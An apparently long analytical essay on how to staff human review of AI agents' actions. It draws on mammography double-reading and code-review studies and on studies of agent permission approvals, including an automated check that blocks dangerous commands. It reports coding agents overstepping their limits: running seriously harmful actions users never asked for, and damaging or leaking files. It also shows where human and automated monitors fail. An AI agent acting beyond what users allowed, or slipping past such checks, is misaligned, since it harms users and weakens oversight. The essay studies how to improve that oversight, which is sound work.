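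RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography* describes a Norwegian study of 121 radiologists and almost 2.4 million readings. The false alarm rate was 6.7% for radiologists who had read 500 mammograms during the study and 3.6% for those who had read 20,000, while the catch rate stayed at 88% to 89%.

Practice can improve reviewers' ability to catch errors even when their catch rate stays the same. At a catch rate of 88%, the radiologists' fall in false alarms means that d′, a measure of how well they distinguish women with cancer from women without it, rose from about 2.7 to 3.0. If the practised radiologists had recalled women as readily as the beginners did, the bell-curve model implies that they would have caught about 93% of cancers. They seem to have used their better judgement to spare healthy women further tests. An employer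 who cares more about missed errors could ask practised reviewers to reject more AI output.

The gains from reading more mammograms have an upper limit. In Norway, radiologists who read more than 10,000 a year caught fewer cancers. Solveig Roth Hoff, who led the study, thinks this may reflect fatigue. A European guideline group suggests reading between 3,500 and 11,000 a year, according to *A survey by the European Society of Breast Imaging on radiologists' preferences*.

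Neither national study proves that practice caused the difference. In England, centres may have encouraged their most accurate readers to take on more work. People who read more also have longer sessions, and some evidence suggests that false alarms become rarer as a session goes on. The English researchers lacked data on readers' years of experience and did not adjust for differences between readers or between the women screened.

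*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compared 28 radiologists reading the same 200 mammograms, which removed the differences between patients. The 21 who read mammograms routinely caught 85% of the cancers, and the other 7 caught 84%. As in the national data, the main difference was in false alarms, with a rate of 34% for the routine readers and 44% for the others. Individual catch rates ranged from 63% to 97% in both groups, so routine practice was a poor predictor of how many cancers a radiologist would miss.

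### Practice with feedback

Reviewers may learn more from practice if they find out whether they were right. *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance* (Buist, Anderson and Smith, 2014) compared 96 American radiologists by how often they examined the follow-up images of women they had recalled themselves. Those who did this at most 25 times a year caught 81.1% of cancers, and those who did it more than 50 times caught 87.0%. Buist and colleagues think this supports the idea that feedback improves performance.

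But the group with the most follow-up also had a higher false alarm rate, 10.3% compared with 6.7% in the group with little follow-up, which makes d′ about 2.4 in both. The radiologists with the most follow-up seem to have been readier to recall women and no better at telling who had cancer. Their higher recall rate could also have caused the extra follow-up, since a radiologist who recalls more women has more of them to follow up. Buist and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing each year's follow-up work with the next year's performance, but a radiologist who recalls many women one year will probably do so again the next. Feedback may still help, but these results are weak evidence that it does.

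Better evidence that specific practice matters comes from people without a medical degree. England trains some radiographers, the staff who take the images, to read mammograms too. In *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, 235 of these radiographers found about as many cancers as the 445 doctors and recalled about as many women. They had nearly as much practice as the doctors, with a median of about 16,000 mammograms over the three years. A smaller group of more senior radiographers found as many cancers but recalled somewhat more women.

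A short course probably doesn't give reviewers enough expertise. After six months of training, the radiographers in *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* caught a median of 73.3% of the cancers in a deliberately difficult test, with a false alarm rate of 49.5%. American radiologists who had read the same images in their ordinary work caught 86.7%, with a false alarm rate of 38.9%. The test contained only 15 cancers, so these detection rates correspond to 11 and 13 cancers.

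These results make a reasonable case for training people to review one kind of action well. A company that wants someone to approve an agent's database commands might not need a senior engineer if the reviewer has judged a great many such commands. Mammogram readers have an advantage, though, because screening images are much more alike than the actions of a general-purpose agent.

### Knowing the code under review

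The mammogram studies don't measure the effect of knowing a particular system, because each woman's images are new to the reader. Code reviewers, by contrast, may return to the same file for years.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. They gathered 516 code reviews in which someone pointed out a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that introduced one. They built a statistical model to find which features of a review were associated with catching a defect. If one review that caught a defect and one that missed a defect were picked at random, the model would score the first higher about 91% of the time.

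Reviewers who were more familiar with a file, measured by the share of its earlier reviews they had taken part in, tended to catch more defects (odds ratio 1.83). Taken at face value, a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching a defect in a file they had never reviewed would have about a 65% chance if they had taken part in every earlier review of it. Each additional review a person had done, on any file, was associated with slightly lower odds of catching a defect (odds ratio 0.99), though the effect could be large over several hundred reviews.

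Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may get tired or rush, or that finding security defects takes a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. The project might also give its hardest changes to its most experienced reviewers, which would make them look worse than they are.

Two other results fit the idea that knowing the system matters. The odds of catching a defect fell by about a quarter with each additional directory a change touched, and a reviewer of a change that touches many parts of a program needs to know all of them. Reviewers also did better with defects that a few lines reveal. They caught 71 of 75 failures to release a resource, such as memory, after use, but only 3 of 65 uses of a resource that had already been released or had expired. A reviewer can often spot the latter only by following the resource through a lot of code.

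These fractions are not catch rates, because the researchers collected successful and failed reviews differently. They found the successes by searching comments for 105 words, including the names of risky functions such as strcpy, and the failures by tracing security bugs that developers had later fixed. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of dangerous functions in the data, but an overlooked use of strcpy would enter the data only if someone later reported it as a security bug. Defects that are easy to name in a comment therefore had a better chance of counting as caught. The finding about familiar files is less exposed to this problem, but it comes from a single project, and reviewers were not assigned to files at random.

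This is an argument for sending an AI agent's approval requests to the person who knows the task and the system, even if a more senior person is available.

### Years in the job

The years of experience listed on a CV are a poor guide to who will catch errors. Rawashdeh and colleagues found that, among radiologists, long experience did not make up for reading fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year. In *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background* (Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues, 2023), 22 British radiographers read 60 test cases, and their catch rates did vary with years in the role. But catch rates also varied with how many mammograms they read each week and each year, and with so few people it is hard to separate the effect of years from that of practice.

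Experience also predicted little about the quality of programmers' work. In *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) studied programmers on the same kind of Personal Software Process course that supplied much of the evidence on slow code reading, and counted the defects found when they tested their programs. In a group of 348, after he removed outliers, there were around 12 defects per 1,000 lines, and each additional year of experience was associated with 0.02 fewer. Even at the favourable end of the margin of error, ten more years would correspond to a reduction of less than two defects per 1,000 lines. Academic degrees didn't predict quality either. The number of programming languages a person knew predicted it in only one of Paulk's data sets, and no longer did so after he removed the outliers.

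Paulk did find that programmers' ability, which he measured separately, affected quality. He studied people who wrote short programs and checked their own work, so the result may not carry over to reviewing a large system that someone else built. He suggests that deeper knowledge could matter more in complex programs.

In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in other people's code, a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective. The missed flaws may have been beyond the developers' knowledge, or the developers may have stopped looking too soon, so the experiment does not show how many they were capable of finding.

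Because individual reviewers differ so much and their CVs predict so little, an employer would do better to test them on deliberately planted errors of the kind they will face. The test should also count false alarms, because in the 2013 experiment the developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist.

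## The case for a second independent reader

People who favour double reading argue that reviewers miss different things, so two ordinary reviews can catch more errors than one longer or more expert review. In the 2013 experiment, two of the developers working together might have found all seven vulnerabilities.

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of errors, and one person's misses have nothing to do with the other's. The second then catches 70% of the 30% that the first let through, and only 9% get past both. If each catches a share p, the pair catches

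1 − (1 − p)².

At 70% each, two reviewers catch 91% and a third would bring the total to 97%.

On the time curve used earlier, one reviewer who could eventually recognise every error would also reach 91% by looking for twice as long. A second person has the advantage over extra time when the first reviewer's ceiling is lower. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and could never recognise more than 80% reaches only 79% by doubling the time. Adding a colleague with exactly the same gaps in knowledge would also bring the total to 79%, but one with unrelated gaps would bring it to 91%.

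### Shared blind spots

Suppose half of the errors concern security and half concern accounting. Every reviewer in this invented example catches 70% of errors overall.

| Pair | First reviewer: security, accounting | Second reviewer: security, accounting | Pair's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weak spots | 70%, 70% | 70%, 70% | 91% |
| Same weak spot | 100%, 40% | 100%, 40% | 82% |
| Different weak spots | 100%, 40% | 40%, 100% | 100% |

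When both reviewers find the same errors hard, the pair's catch rate is lower than the formula gives. The shortfall equals the variance in the chance of catching each error. In the middle row, the chances are 100% and 40%, with an average of 70%, so the variance is 0.09 and the pair loses nine points. Reviewers also miss the same errors if they see the same inadequate evidence, as they would in the invoice case if both read only the agent's request.

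### Reading 99,013 mammograms twice

Breast screening in the south of the Netherlands offers a large test of independent second reading. From July 2013 to January 2015, 13 radiologists working in pairs read 99,013 mammograms, and the second reader did not know the first one's verdict. All of them read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, so the second reader was no more a specialist than the first. If either reader wanted a woman recalled for tests, the programme recalled her.

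The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. Each additional cancer found took about 1,200 extra readings and 7.5 extra recalls, 6.5 of them false alarms. The first reader needed about 160 readings and 4.8 recalls for each cancer.

Adding a second reader probably caught more cancers than the first reader would have caught alone by recalling women more readily. Doctors eventually diagnosed 866 cancers in the group, including those that appeared in the two years after screening. The first reader caught 71% of them, and the pair caught 81%. By the bell-curve formula, a first reader who accepted as many false alarms as the pair would have caught about 74%.

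The same figures can be used to test whether the two readers' misses were independent. The first reader missed 250 of the 866 cancers. An equally good second reader whose misses were unrelated to the first's would have caught 71% of those, or about 178, but the actual second reader caught 82.

This comparison is unfair to the readers, mainly because some of the later cancers were not visible at screening. In *Interval breast cancer characteristics before, during and after the transition* (van Bommel, Weber and colleagues, 2017), two radiologists looked back at the mammograms of women in the same region whose cancers appeared between screenings. Among women with at least two digital screenings, they judged that readers had missed 28% of these cancers, another 14% had shown minimal signs, and 58% had not been visible. The next table applies those shares to the 162 cancers that appeared between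 screenings in the main study.

| Between-screening cancers counted as visible | Visible cancers the first reader missed | Expected from an equally good independent reader |
|---|---|---|
| All | 250 | 178 |
| Missed or minimal signs | 157 | 125 |
| Missed only | 134 | 110 |
| None | 88 | 77 |

The actual figure of 82 is consistent with the two readers making independent errors only if almost none of the later cancers was visible. That is unlikely, although the radiologists who looked back probably overestimated how many were visible. They knew that each woman had cancer, and *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a study in which reviewers with more information classed more cancers as missed. The two readers probably shared some blind spots, but nobody can say exactly how many.

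The second readers also seem to have been better than the first. Coolen, Lameijer and colleagues, in *Characteristics of screen-detected cancers following concordant or discordant recalls*, counted how often the two readers agreed on the same 99,013 mammograms. Their percentages imply that both readers found 598 of the cancers, the first alone found 18 and the second alone found 82. The second reader would therefore have found 680 without the first. The first reader's verdicts added only 18 cancers, along with 385 recalls, or about 21 recalls for each added cancer.

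Second readers did better elsewhere too. In London, *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that the second reader had spotted 69% of the 57 cancers that only one reader noticed. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern across England and suggests that more senior readers may tend to read second. If that also happened in the Netherlands, some of the 82 extra cancers were found because the second reader was more skilled, not because there were two readers.

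Two features of the Dutch programme could also have affected the result. Both radiologists could see whether the person who took the images would have recalled the woman, which may have made their verdicts more alike. The first reader also knew that someone else would look, and might have searched harder if reading alone.

The evidence two readers are given can limit how much they catch, as a trial in Oslo shows. According to *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, two readings of ordinary mammograms found 146 and 152 cancers, or 175 between them. Single readings of three-dimensional images of the same women each found more cancers, 194 and 189.

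### When the two disagree

The Dutch rule of acting on either reader's suspicion catches the most errors, but it also acts on false alarms from both readers. Another option is arbitration, in which a third reader or a group settles disagreements. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions, 10 of them bad, and reviewers with a 70% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate. It assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that an equally accurate third reviewer decides without influence from the other two.

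| Rule | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 7 | 99 |
| Stop if either of two objects | 9 | 188 |
| Stop only if both object | 5 | 10 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 8 | 28 |

Arbitration stops slightly more bad actions than a single reviewer does, and it stops far fewer good ones. It requires 1,000 second reviews and about 180 third reviews.

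Arbiters can also overrule a reader who was right. In Norway, radiologists discuss every mammogram that either reader has marked as at all suspicious. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the screening of 487,118 women. For 23% of the cancers that screening detected, only one reader had marked the mammogram, so requiring both readers' marks would have missed these cancers. But the radiologists also dismissed 30,242 cases after discussion, and 117 of those women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of these cancers may have been unrelated to the original mark.

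### Hiding the first verdict

An earlier study in the same Dutch region compared blinded and unblinded double reading by alternating between them each month, over 87,487 mammograms. Blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for unblinded pairs. For every 1,000 women, blinding led to 4.4 more recalls and 0.9 more cancers found at screening, although the increase in cancers found could have been due to chance. The monthly alternation makes this better evidence than a comparison between different hospitals.

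In England, where arbiters settle disagreements between readers, hiding the first reader's verdict from the second was instead associated with fewer recalls. Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted a recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that verdict and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way. Second readers therefore seem to have followed some of the first readers' decisions to recall, but not their decisions against it.

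The opposite effects on recalls make sense under the two rules. In the Netherlands every disagreement led to a recall, so more disagreement meant more recalls. In England, when the second reader copies the first reader's alarm, the case skips the arbiter, who might have dismissed it. The share of cancers caught in England was about 82% with or without blinding. Some of the difference in recalls there probably came from the screening centres, because first readers, who had no verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded.

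Second readers may be more likely to copy a first reader who is senior to them. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish cases in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it included only 11 readers, and the researchers did not know who had looked at the first opinion. A company that asks a junior employee to confirm a manager's approval of an AI agent's action would have good reason to hide the manager's answer from the employee.

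### One, two or four code inspectors

In NASA's inspection records, the effect of larger teams could not be separated from that of slower reading. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues tested team size directly at Lucent, a telecommunications company. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each piece of code for a new compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Some pieces went to two separate teams. The reviewers were professional developers, who read the code alone and then met to agree on a list of defects.

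Inspections by two people found more defects per 1,000 lines than inspections by one, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting reviewers into separate teams did not help. Two people working separately did about as well as a pair, and two pairs did about as well as a team of four. The second person was worth adding, but the third and fourth apparently were not, because effort rose with the number of reviewers.

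This is puzzling because the reviewers seldom found the same defects. In at least half of the inspections by two or four people, no two reviewers' lists overlapped. People who each catch a small share of the defects will rarely find the same ones even if their strengths are identical, so the lack of overlap doesn't show that these reviewers had different strengths. Inspections typically found about 12 real defects per 1,000 lines, or fewer than four in an average piece of code, which left little room for overlap.

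Four reviewers should find more defects in total than two if each finds as many and their findings overlap no more. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger meetings rejected some real defects, since teams of four rejected a greater share of what their members had reported. The benefit of larger teams may also have gone undetected by chance, because only 13 inspections used four reviewers. Like the Cisco and NASA figures, the results do not give catch rates.

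### Whether a partner makes people try less

A reviewer who knows that a colleague will check the same item may look less carefully, an effect psychologists call social loafing. If this lowers each reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 50%, then by the formula the pair would catch 75% of errors, barely more than the 70% that one careful reviewer would catch alone.

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested the objection with images made to resemble mammograms. Participants searched for a rare letter E, either alone or as the first or second member of a supposed pair. When the second person could not see the first one's marks, neither put in less effort than people working alone. Solo searchers found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%. The individual members of the pairs found 50% and 46%. Their misses were close to independent,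 since the formula gives 73% for those rates. Every target was visible enough for several participants to find, unlike some cancers.

In a second experiment, the second searcher saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between second and solo searchers could have been due to chance. When the partner's marks stopped appearing in the last part of the experiment, pairs still found 67% of the targets, while solo searchers found 36%.

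These results are reassuring, but each group had only about 20 people working for roughly an hour, so the experiments could have missed a moderate loss of effort. Cymek also describes less encouraging work. In two aviation studies, pairs who monitored an autopilot together detected no more failures than individuals. In a simulated chemical plant, people with a partner checked so many fewer automated decisions that a pair together checked no more than one person working alone.

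People may also pay less attention when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were correct until the last part of the experiment, when it missed five defects. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups had taken their time and uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, so a supervisor who monitored only how long people looked would probably not have noticed the difference.

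## The case for letting software check first

Software can also check an AI's work before a person does. People who favour this option argue that extra time, expertise and second readers only help if people are paying attention, and that someone who has to approve everything soon stops paying attention. Nearly all of an AI agent's actions are harmless, so reviewers learn that clicking "approve" is almost always right. Supporters therefore think software should check every action and people should see only a few.

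Suppose a reviewer has one hour to check 1,000 actions, or 3.6 seconds each. On the time curve used earlier, with a ceiling of 80% and a T of two minutes, this reviewer catches about 2% of the errors. Now suppose software passes on only 50 actions, which include nine-tenths of the errors. The reviewer never sees the other tenth, but now has 72 seconds for each action and catches 36% of the errors among the 50, or 32% of all errors.

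In this example, the software only selects what the reviewer sees, and the reviewer makes the decision. Software could also block actions automatically, but the evidence for that use is different.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic compared an automated check with paid testers, who each encountered one planted command. The check is part of Claude Code's auto mode. As Anthropic explained in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval, and a second AI model judges most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

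The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

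Asking the testers about everything the check allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943. If they had also been asked to confirm the 937 commands it blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, they would have let 800 of them through. A warning on the screen might have made them more careful, but the study did not test that. The check's advantage in this comparison depends on its blocking commands without needing a person's approval.

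The testers also did worst on the commands the check missed, stopping only 6 of the 116 it allowed. If their catches had been unrelated to its misses, they would have stopped about 16, and chance alone would rarely produce a number as low as 6. Perhaps some commands were harder than others for both people and software to recognize as dangerous.

Testers refused about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate did not change. This supports the idea that repeated approvals make people less attentive, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. But tiredness during the session can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands near the beginning. They may already have had a habit of approving requests, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared much about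 a project that wasn't theirs.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers leave it running longer. It says business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. It also built the check and commissioned the study, so the planted commands may have resembled those the check was designed to block. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the check's 89% is weak evidence of how it would handle others.

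Each tester saw one planted command, which is enough to estimate an average but not to tell how testers differ. Perhaps about one tester in seven was careful throughout, or perhaps every tester was careful about one time in seven. An employer could solve the problem by finding the careful people in the first case, but not in the second.

The testers probably caught fewer commands because they had no stake in the code. But even if working on their own projects had tripled their catch rate to 41%, the check would still have caught more than twice as many. People can do much better when they expect trouble. Players of the online approval game caught about two-thirds of threats, and participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues stopped 76% of harmful requests when the screen showed them the relevant facts. Those tests used different requests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable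 with the check's 89%, but they suggest that the check's lead over an attentive reviewer is much smaller than its lead over the testers.

The August study gives no false alarm rate for either side, but Anthropic published figures in March for an earlier version of the check. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, a check with these rates would stop about 8 bad actions and 4 good ones. The invented human reviewer stopped 7 bad actions and 99 good ones. So the check did not get its catch rate by blocking nearly everything.

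The test included only 52 bad actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later, so the test excluded bad actions that nobody noticed. The check may miss a larger share of those.

The check works in two stages. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. A slower second stage then reconsidered everything the first had flagged. It removed most of the false alarms but also cleared some bad actions, raising the share of bad actions missed to 17%.

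A company could have a person do that second stage instead. In the 1,000-action example, the reviewer would receive about 84 good actions and 9 bad ones. The first stage flags 93.4% of all bad actions, and 83% are still flagged after the software's second stage, so the reviewer would have to catch about 89% of the bad actions they receive to do as well. A rested specialist might manage that, but the testers caught a far smaller share.

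In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The user is a better judge of what they agreed to than any software. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

### What people do when nobody is testing them

Few users seem to review that carefully. Their settings are better evidence of this than their 97% approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval requests turned off altogether. For these users, an automated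 check replaces almost no human review.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

Evidence from outside the company also suggests that many people give up on approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that could let them do so. The reports covered 13 products. Human review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. A few involved both.

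These reports can't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it did no harm and people have little reason to post about a bad command they refused. Asking users first would not have prevented all 80 cases either, since users might have clicked "approve" anyway. The 31 unclear requests also point to a different remedy, which is to give people more information about what each command does, however few commands they see.

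For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after approving so many similar requests, "I stopped caring".

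Many of these practitioners already screen some requests themselves. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. But a person has to read a request carefully to notice that it is unusual, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may have been more careful than most users, or only believed they were.

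### Whether a shorter queue makes people more careful

If too many requests are the problem, people should catch more errors when software removes the harmless ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* has data that can test this. Its participants, who did not work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day. One group of 34 had to decide whether to approve each of the assistant's 18 actions. Another group of 44 saw only the 10 actions that an AI model forwarded to them, including all 7 that went beyond the task.

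| | Approved every action | Saw only what software passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 |
| Requests that went too far | 39% | 70% |
| Total time deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Average time per request | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

The software picked the right requests, and people seem to have spent longer on each, but they blocked a slightly smaller share of the bad ones. That difference could easily be due to chance in groups this small. People may also have taken longer because the mix of requests was harder. A session of 18 actions is too short to cause much fatigue, so the experiment could not show whether a lighter load keeps people alert over weeks of work.

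Many of the overreaching actions also looked helpful, and screening can't stop people from approving an action they see and like. For example, 84% of the people who saw only the selected requests let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

A third group of 35 people wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. In 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to be asked each time. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about under these rules. So people may be reluctant to automate decisions even when they will approve most of what they are asked about.

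Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to examine what fatigue would do over a longer queue. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first, but becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests, C. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the nth request is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

If C is 25, for instance, the chance stays at 100% through the 25th request, falls to 60% by the 45th and stops falling at 20%. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that an AI model had scored for risk, and varied how many went to the reviewer.

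| Requests before fatigue (C) | Best share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to a reviewer was worse in every case. This follows from the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers. The set also contained many hard cases, and a person should have seen two-thirds of the actions, so the best shares to send for review are much higher than they would be in ordinary work.

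Anthropic's two catch rates allow a rougher estimate. If people stop 17% of dangerous commands in a short queue and 5% in a long one, a filter that shortens the queue helps as long as it sends them at least three in ten of the dangerous commands. That standard is easy to meet, but people would still stop at most 17% of dangerous commands. The much larger gain in Anthropic's study came from letting software make the decision.

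### Approving a plan instead of each command

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan explains in plain language what the agent intends to do, and it arrives before the user has turned to something else. The difference suggests that people might review better if they made fewer, larger decisions.

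The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but only weak evidence that they find the errors in them. Users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, and nobody knows how many of the plans were bad. If half of them needed changes, users let many bad plans through, but if only a tenth did, most of the rejected plans were sound.

A good plan can also go wrong after the user approves it. In the invoice case, the user could have approved a sound plan before the agent read the vendor's note. Even with plan approval, someone or something still needs to check what the agent does.

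Zhong and colleagues propose that users review all of an agent's changes together at the end. They built a file system that keeps those changes apart from the user's real files until that review. It also lets the agent see and undo the effects of its own commands. Agents corrected the damage themselves in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold, which helps only if the user notices what is wrong.

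Just over half of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they already check the result after the agent has finished. One advantage is that the user sees what the commands did to the files instead of guessing from the commands. But bundling a hundred changes into one approval removes ninety-nine interruptions without reducing the amount to read. Someone who approves the bundle after fifteen seconds has reviewed each change even less than before.

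A final review is also too late to prevent some harm. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish whether the user recovered, 40% involved damage that nobody could undo. Holding back changes to files would prevent many of these losses, but it would not stop a password from leaking. Their system therefore still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### One radiologist or two

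Breast screening offers a stronger test of software that directs people's attention. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

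| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 93 | 82 |

The software reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Each mammogram normally gets two readings, so this reduction left an average of about 1.1, which means roughly one mammogram in eight got a second reader. In the Dutch programme described earlier, second readers found one more cancer for about every 1,200 extra readings. In Sweden, the software directed most second readings to the women most likely to have cancer.

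The false alarm rates were equal, so the radiologists with AI did not catch more cancers just by recalling more women. By the bell-curve formula, d′ was about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without. But the difference in catch rates probably exaggerates the benefit. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while only 11 fewer appeared later with AI (82, compared with 93). The totals are about 420 with AI and 355 without, though two random groups of equal size should have about the same number of cancers. Without AI, some of the extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed only after the two-year follow-up, or never.

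The drop from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI made screening worse, and decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in the rate of cancers found between screenings. The results make an increase of more than 18% unlikely. This is good evidence that the programme could cut nearly half of the reading without missing many more cancers.

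In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores, so a person could still catch a cancer that the software had ranked as unlikely. The trial is therefore not evidence that software can replace radiologists. In auto mode, by contrast, an action that the check allows goes ahead without anyone seeing it. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed.

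The reviewers also differed in how much they caught. A trained radiologist reading alone catches most cancers. The first readers in the Dutch programme caught 71%, and without them patients would depend on the software alone. Anthropic's testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check had missed, so removing them would have let only 6 more through. The decision to keep a person behind the software should depend on how many of its misses that person would catch, and a specialist who knows the system might catch far more than 6 in 116.

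Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. The product's user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, also lists manual approval as best for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. But in the Chromium OS project, reviewers who were less familiar with a file tended to catch fewer of its security defects.

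## Whether an AI's mistakes are harder to catch than a person's

Most of the catch rates so far come from people checking other people's code or looking for disease in an image. They are a good guide to staffing an AI agent's approval step only if an AI's mistakes are about as easy to notice. An AI's mistakes may be harder to notice, because an AI model can write a wrong answer as neatly as a right one, whereas a colleague who rushed a report may also leave typos and missing pages that put a reviewer on guard.

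Each of the four views depends on whether an AI's mistakes are harder to catch than a person's. If an AI's errors only take longer to find, its reviewers need more time than the older studies suggest. If ordinary reviewers can't recognise the errors at all, extra time won't help and the case for using experts gets stronger. If most people trust AI too much, two reviewers will tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second will help less than the formula for independent reviewers predicts. If reviewers catch few of the errors in AI work, the case for checking it with software also gets stronger.

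Reviewers might do worse with an AI's work because its errors are harder to see, because reviewers check less carefully when they know a machine did the work, or because people are more likely to overlook a mistake in a finished answer than to make it themselves. Few experiments separate these causes.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

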